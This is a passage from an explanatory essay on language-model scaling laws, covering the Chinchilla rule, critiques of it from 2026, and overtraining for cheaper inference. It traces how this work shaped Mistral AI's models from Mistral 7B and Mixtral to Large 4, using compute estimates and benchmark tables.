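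Adjusting the decay made little difference, and the exponent reaches 0.50 in the final row without any decay. Pearce and Song also found that the schedule hardly affected the exponent. So Hoffmann and colleagues were right that Kaplan's exponent was too high, but mostly wrong about why. The two explanations differ on how much the counting matters, partly because they start from different values of Kaplan's exponent. It was 0.88 before a correction for batch size and 0.73 after it, and Porian's team began near the higher figure.

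### Tests in 2026

The fixed-budget method became the most popular of the three, and Meta used it to plan Llama 3. In *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026), Czech, Xu and colleagues showed that the method can be biased even with perfect data. It fits a parabola to the valley, but unless α equals β, one side of the valley is steeper than the other, so the bottom of the parabola misses the true minimum. The error is small on noise-free data generated from the published Chinchilla equation. Extrapolated to 10²⁴ FLOPs, the recommended number of tokens was 0.3% too low when the test models covered a narrow range of sizes and 5.1% too low when they covered a very wide one.

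A worse problem arises when the range of sizes isn't centred on the valley, whose position real studies have to guess. For Llama 3, Czech and colleagues estimated that the method recommended about 60% more tokens than a direct fit of the equation, which would waste 6.5% of the compute. For the Chinchilla data, extrapolated to Chinchilla's own budget, the estimated waste was 37.9%, or 12.5% after they removed badly placed runs and unclear valleys. These estimates depend on the equation being correct and on data read from charts. Still, they suggest that fitting the equation properly is the safer method. When Czech's team fitted it to 217 Chinchilla runs below 10²¹ FLOPs, they got 0.56 to 0.57 for a, which is slightly above one half and well below Kaplan's figure.

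Fitting the equation requires runs with very different ratios of tokens to parameters. If every run uses 20 tokens per parameter, model size and data always rise together, and their effects on the loss can't be separated. In *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026) worked out how widely the ratios need to vary and found that 13 of 24 published designs fell short. The Chinchilla runs, with ratios from 0.04 to 341, passed comfortably.

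The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is less general than the equal scaling of size and data. For *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (2026), Limisiewicz, Pagnoni and colleagues trained nearly 1,000 models, varying the average token length from 1 byte (about one letter of English) to 12. The best model size and amount of data still grew at nearly the same rate as compute increased, with exponents of about 0.52 and 0.48. But the best ratio of data to parameters stayed constant only when they measured data in bytes, at about 60 bytes per parameter. That is about 13 tokens per parameter with a common tokenizer that averages 4.57 bytes per token, and 60 with single-byte tokens. A developer who changes tokenizer should therefore keep the ratio of bytes to parameters constant, not the ratio of tokens to parameters.

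There is also a question about the equation itself. It adds up a size term and a data term, which implies that the benefit of extra data is the same for a small model as for a large one. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found that this fails when a model has very little or very much data for its size. They raised the sum of the two terms to a power k:

L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k.

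With k = 1, this is the Chinchilla equation. On two newer sets of training runs, the best k was between 0.31 and 0.45. For the largest held-out runs in one set, the new equation cut the average error from 5.2% to 0.7%, though in the other set the error hardly changed. On the original Chinchilla measurements, k was much closer to 1 and the two equations were about equally accurate, so DeepMind's data gave little reason to prefer the new one. The best ratio of tokens to parameters fell with compute in one of the newer sets and rose in the other, which is another reason not to treat a ratio of 20 as constant.

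The errors at the extremes matter because developers now routinely overtrain small models to make them cheaper to run. In a survey of 257 models, *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (2026) reports a median of 1,040 tokens per parameter for standard models with 1 to 10 billion parameters, about three times the highest ratio in the Chinchilla runs.

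## How far did this work shape Mistral AI's first models?

In the first half of 2023, before they had a product, Mistral's founders wrote a seven-page document for investors, *mistral.ai strategic memo* (Mistral AI). Smith and Lewin (2023) published it that June in *See the pitch memo that raised €105m for four-week-old startup Mistral*. The founders wrote that they and their first employees knew how to train "the strongest model for a given computational budget". This is the problem the Chinchilla paper addresses, and they listed that paper first among Mensch's achievements. One investor told Smith and Lewin that a key reason for backing the company was that few people had the founders' kind of experience.

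The founders also promised "small but super-efficient models", but they gave privacy as the reason. Customers could run such models on their own servers or devices without sending sensitive data to anyone. For the first half of 2024, the founders planned a helpful assistant that would run on a laptop with 16 GB of memory. Mistral 7B met the size target months early, since its 7.3 billion parameters take up 14.6 GB at the usual two bytes each.

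The founders meant small models to be only the start. In the same memo, they expected to need another 200 million in late 2024 to train models better than GPT-4, which was OpenAI's best model at the time.

They also claimed that their know-how would make training 10 to 100 times more efficient than public methods. They didn't define efficiency or name the methods, and the public evidence points to a much smaller gain. Mistral told Smith for *‘The economics of trading equity for compute are not great’* (2023) that Mistral 7B took about 200,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one processor). The natural comparison is Meta's 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 13B, which Mistral 7B beat on most tests. *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (2025) gives 162 megawatt-hours for its training. At 400 watts per chip, that is about 400,000 hours on Nvidia A100s, the chips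 Meta used, or somewhat fewer if the figure includes cooling.

So Mistral got a better model in about half the chip time. Its most favourable comparison is with a hypothetical Llama 2 model three times the size of Mistral 7B, which would have taken about three times the compute. Both savings are well short of tenfold. If Mistral used the newer, faster H100 chips, the real saving was even smaller.

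### Counting the cost of use

Chinchilla's rule of about 20 tokens per parameter makes the best use of training compute but does not account for the cost of running the model afterwards. *Mistral 7B* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2023), which Mensch co-wrote, cited Hoffmann and colleagues as an example of work on scaling in two dimensions, capability and training cost, and called the problem "rather 3 dimensional", with inference cost as the third. When inference cost matters, it can make sense to overtrain a model, which means training it on more data than is compute-optimal for its size.

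The refitted Chinchilla equation from Besiroglu and colleagues shows why. Suppose a developer wants the quality of a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens, which follows the rule of 20 tokens per parameter. A 7-billion-parameter model needs more data to match it, because its smaller size raises its loss. By the equation, it needs about 576 billion tokens, or 82 per parameter.

| | 13 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
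|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 260 billion | 576 billion |
| Loss from limited size | 0.146 | 0.182 |
| Loss from limited data | 0.139 | 0.104 |
| Total predicted loss | 2.103 | 2.103 |
| Training compute (FLOPs) | 2.03 × 10²² | 2.42 × 10²² |
| FLOPs per token in use | 2.6 × 10¹⁰ | 1.4 × 10¹⁰ |

The smaller model takes 3.9 × 10²¹ more FLOPs to train but uses 1.2 × 10¹⁰ fewer for every token it processes for users. It therefore makes up the difference after roughly 330 billion tokens. By 2 trillion tokens, it would have used 28% less compute in total than the larger model.

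The break-even point is sensitive to the coefficients. With the Chinchilla paper's unrounded original coefficients, the smaller model would need only about 466 billion training tokens and would even take slightly less compute to train.

Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, formalised this accounting a few months after Mistral 7B came out. Hoffmann's team had fixed the compute and minimised the loss. Sardana's team fixed the loss and minimised lifetime compute,

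6 × N × (training tokens) + 2 × N × (tokens in use).

They also compared models with 13 and 7 billion parameters. With the original coefficients and 2 trillion tokens of use, the smaller model saved 17%. The method requires a developer to guess the demand before training and assumes that two models of equal quality would attract the same demand.

To see whether overtraining keeps working, Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models on 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter. The loss kept falling, even at 10,000 for their smallest model. But it fell more slowly than predicted by an equation fitted to ordinary token-to-parameter ratios, so such equations overstate the benefit of heavy overtraining.

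Extra data also can't remove the loss that comes from limited size. By the refitted equation, a 7-billion-parameter model with unlimited data could at best match a compute-optimal model with roughly 45 billion parameters. A company that wants to compete with the largest models eventually has to build larger models itself.

### Mistral 7B

Two features of Mistral 7B's design make it cheaper to run, and both came from earlier work by other researchers. Both involve attention, the operation that lets each token draw on the tokens before it. The model stores a key and a value for every token. It uses the key to calculate how relevant the token is to later tokens, and the value holds the information they draw from it. This store, called the cache, grows with the length of the text and limits how many users one chip can serve.

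- **Grouped-query attention** makes several attention heads share keys and values. Each layer of Mistral 7B has 32 heads, which work in parallel, but only 8 sets of keys and values. The cache is a quarter of the size it would be with one set per head.
- **Sliding-window attention** lets each layer look back only 4,096 tokens. Older information can still get through indirectly, because each layer passes it up to 4,096 tokens further along. Over 32 layers, that gives a theoretical reach of about 131,000 tokens. The cache stops growing at 4,096 tokens, which makes it eight times smaller for a text of 32,000.

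Jiang and colleagues compared the model with Llama 2 (all scores in per cent):

| Test | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 60.1 | 44.4 | 55.6 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 52.2 | 16.0 | 34.3 |
| HumanEval (writing code) | 30.5 | 11.6 | 18.9 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 81.3 | 77.1 | 80.7 |
| TriviaQA (facts) | 69.9 | 63.8 | 69.6 |
| Natural Questions (facts) | 28.8 | 24.7 | 29.0 |

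The paper "Mistral 7B" says the model beat Llama 2 13B on every benchmark, but its table shows the larger model slightly ahead on Natural Questions. Mistral ran all the tests itself, using the same procedure for every model, which made the comparison more even but not independent. There was some outside evidence for the chat version. Visitors to a public website who chose between anonymous answers preferred it to the Llama 2 13B chat model 5,020 times to 4,143, or 55% of the time.

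Mistral estimated that the model performed like a Llama 2 more than three times its size on reasoning and MMLU, but like one only 1.9 times its size on factual knowledge. Jiang and colleagues attributed the weaker result to the model's small number of parameters, which limits how many facts it can store. Mensch's Retro project at DeepMind had started from the same idea.

Neither the paper nor the release announcement, Mistral AI's *Mistral 7B* (2023), gives the number of training tokens. It can be roughly estimated from Llama 2 7B, which Meta trained on 2 trillion tokens, according to *Llama 2* (2023). The electricity figures imply that Meta's model took about 200,000 A100-hours, roughly as many GPU-hours as Mistral reported for its own. If Mistral also used A100s, it could have trained on about 2 trillion tokens, or some 270 per parameter. With H100s, it could have trained on more. *Compact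 Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (2024) lists 8 trillion for Mistral in a comparison table, but that would have required chips about four times as fast as Meta's. Whatever the exact number, Mistral 7B almost certainly far exceeded Chinchilla's ratio of tokens to parameters.

### Llama, scarce chips and demand

Mensch's co-founders had already moved from Chinchilla to overtraining. Lample and Lacroix worked on Llama at Meta, as its lead and technical lead according to the memo. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril et al., February 2023) objected that the Chinchilla approach "disregards the *inference* budget". By the paper's reading of the rule, a 10-billion-parameter model should get 200 billion tokens, or 20 per parameter, but Meta's 7-billion-parameter model was still improving after 1 trillion. Meta trained that model on about 150 tokens per parameter, and only the largest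 model, with 65 billion parameters, was close to 20.

Mistral 7B also has the same number of layers and attention heads and the same internal width as Llama's 7-billion-parameter model, and Jiang and colleagues describe their design as Llama with a few changes. Four of their paper's 18 authors had worked on the Llama paper, and two, Mensch and Diego de las Casas, had worked on Chinchilla.

Chinchilla was still relevant, since Touvron and colleagues wrote that its scaling laws had inspired their approach to training Llama. So Mensch's work probably influenced Mistral 7B both through him and through Llama.

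a16z, a venture capital firm that invested in Mistral, made the same connection at the end of 2023. It credited the founders' team with work on both Llama and Chinchilla, which it called the project that "pioneered a focus on small, data-rich models". The firm had an interest in promoting the company, and Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters were small only by comparison with Gopher's 280 billion.

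Computing power was scarce as well. Mensch told Gil that the company started with no GPUs and trained Mistral 7B on about 500, with roughly four months between founding and launch. On 500 GPUs, 200,000 GPU-hours takes about 17 days. But scarcity doesn't explain why the model was so small. If Mistral 7B took about 9 × 10²² FLOPs, which is what 2 trillion tokens would require, the best model for that compute under Chinchilla's rule would have had about 27 billion parameters and trained on 540 billion tokens. The refitted equation predicts a loss of 2.04 for that model and 2.06 for the one Mistral built. Mistral accepted slightly lower quality for its training compute and got a model that needs about a quarter as much compute to run.

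Demand is the best-documented reason Mistral chose 7 billion parameters. Mensch told Gil that the founders saw a community building on Llama's 7-billion-parameter model, which "wasn't good enough", and realised they could make a much better one.

How they made it better is less clear. Mensch told Smith that the team had put a lot of effort "into the data side" and into the training algorithms. If Mistral did use A100s, its model had about the same size, token count and compute as Llama 2 7B, yet scored 16 points higher on MMLU. A scaling law that covers only model size and the amount of data can't explain that gap, so better data would be the most likely cause.

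### Mixtral and the plans for retrieval

Mixtral 8x7B, released in December 2023, is a mixture of experts, the kind of model Mensch had studied at DeepMind. Each layer has eight experts and a router that picks two for each token, then adds their weighted outputs. The experts share the rest of the model, including the attention layers, so the total is 47 billion parameters, not the 56 billion the name suggests. *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) explains that each token uses about 13 billion.

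*Mixtral of Experts* (2024) reports that Mixtral outperformed Llama 2 70B, which uses all 70 billion of its parameters for every token. Mixtral needs about 26 billion FLOPs per token, compared with 140 billion for Llama 2 70B. Its chat version also beat GPT-3.5 Turbo in human evaluations, a result close to the target the founders had set for the end of 2023. But at two bytes per parameter, Mixtral needs about 94 GB of memory, far more than most laptops have.

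De las Casas had shared first authorship of DeepMind's routed-models study with Mensch, so Mistral had two people who knew the method well. But Mistral didn't follow the study's recommendation to use one expert per token out of 64 or 128, a recommendation that covered only much smaller models. Their experience with the method seems to have shaped Mistral's work more than the study's specific findings did.

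In the memo, the founders also planned to use mixtures of experts and retrieval to sell access to special data. A customer could pay extra for a model specialised in finance or law. In Mixtral, however, the team found that the router's choice of expert for each token had more to do with syntax than with subject, especially in the first and last layers.

The retrieval plan was close to Retro. By mid-2024, the founders wanted models that could take in millions of extra words from outside, "effectively merging language models and retriever systems". None of the Mistral models described here works like that. After the company's February 2024 releases, Mensch told Gil that it was building data connectors for its chat assistant, and that longer context windows, which allow more text in the prompt, made retrieval simpler. By 2026, Mistral AI was offering connectors and tool calls that bring in a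 company's data. These give customers much of what the founders promised, but ordinary software finds the text and adds it to the prompt, whereas Retro processed it through special layers inside the model.

### From 7 billion parameters to a trillion

Mensch told Gil that Mistral had worked on efficiency first and then begun to scale up, because models should be larger when more compute is available. This is consistent with the Chinchilla finding that model size and training data should grow together. He added that models should stay "very compressed" and cheap to run. Mistral's later releases show both the increase in scale and the emphasis on efficiency.

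| Model | Released | Total parameters | Parameters used per token | FLOPs per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | September 2023 | 7.3 billion | 7.3 billion | 15 billion |
| Mixtral 8x7B | December 2023 | 47 billion | 13 billion | 26 billion |
| Ministral 3 (three sizes) | December 2025 | 3, 8 and 14 billion | all | 6 to 28 billion |
| Large 3 | December 2025 | 675 billion | 41 billion | 82 billion |
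| Small 4 | March 2026 | 119 billion | 6 billion | 12 billion |
| Medium 3.5 | April 2026 | 128 billion | all | 256 billion |
| Large 4 | October 2026 | 1 trillion | 49 billion | 98 billion |

The Ministral models are the closest successors to Mistral 7B. Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral 3* (2025) presents them as models for laptops and other local devices. The company no longer trains such models from scratch. It starts with a larger finished model, Mistral Small 3.1, removes some layers and narrows others (pruning), then trains what remains to imitate the original's predictions (distillation). It repeats this to produce the smaller sizes one after another. *Ministral 3* (2026) describes the method as much more compute-efficient than training each model separately. Chinchilla's equation doesn't cover this case because it assumes that each model is trained from scratch.

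The meaning of "small" has also changed. Mistral Small 4 does less computation per token than Mistral 7B, but Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral Small 4* (2026) lists four H100s as the minimum needed to run it. The model is cheap to run for a company that serves many users, but far too big for the 16 GB laptop in the memo.

Medium 3.5 departed from the pattern by using all 128 billion of its parameters for every token, which makes it expensive to run but simpler to operate, according to The Decoder's *Mistral's new flagship Medium 3.5 folds chat, reasoning, and code*. The change was short-lived. Mistral AI's *Mistral Medium 3.5* (2026) says the company deprecated the model on 31 October 2026 and now recommends Large 4 instead. Large 4 has nearly eight times as many parameters but needs about 60% less computation per token.

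Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral Large 4* calls the new model the company's largest and most capable. Mistral trained it on 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell GPUs over about two months, or about 5.5 million GPU-hours. That is nearly 28 times as many as for Mistral 7B, and on faster chips. Lample suggested to Franzen (2026) that even larger models would follow (*Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model*). The sales pitch has also changed, and Nolan (2026), in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*, reports that Mistral is aiming it at businesses worried about losing access to closed AI systems.

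Mistral still advertises efficiency, but it now also counts the tokens a model needs to finish a task. In *Mistral Large 4 (Le Chonk) is now open weight*, the company reports that Large 4 roughly tied with GLM-5.3, a leading open model, on an index of coding tasks while using 47% fewer tokens per task. The compute for a task grows with both the number of tokens and the parameters used per token, so using fewer tokens can save as much compute as using a smaller model. Whether Large 4 uses less compute per task than GLM-5.3 also depends on how many parameters each uses per token.
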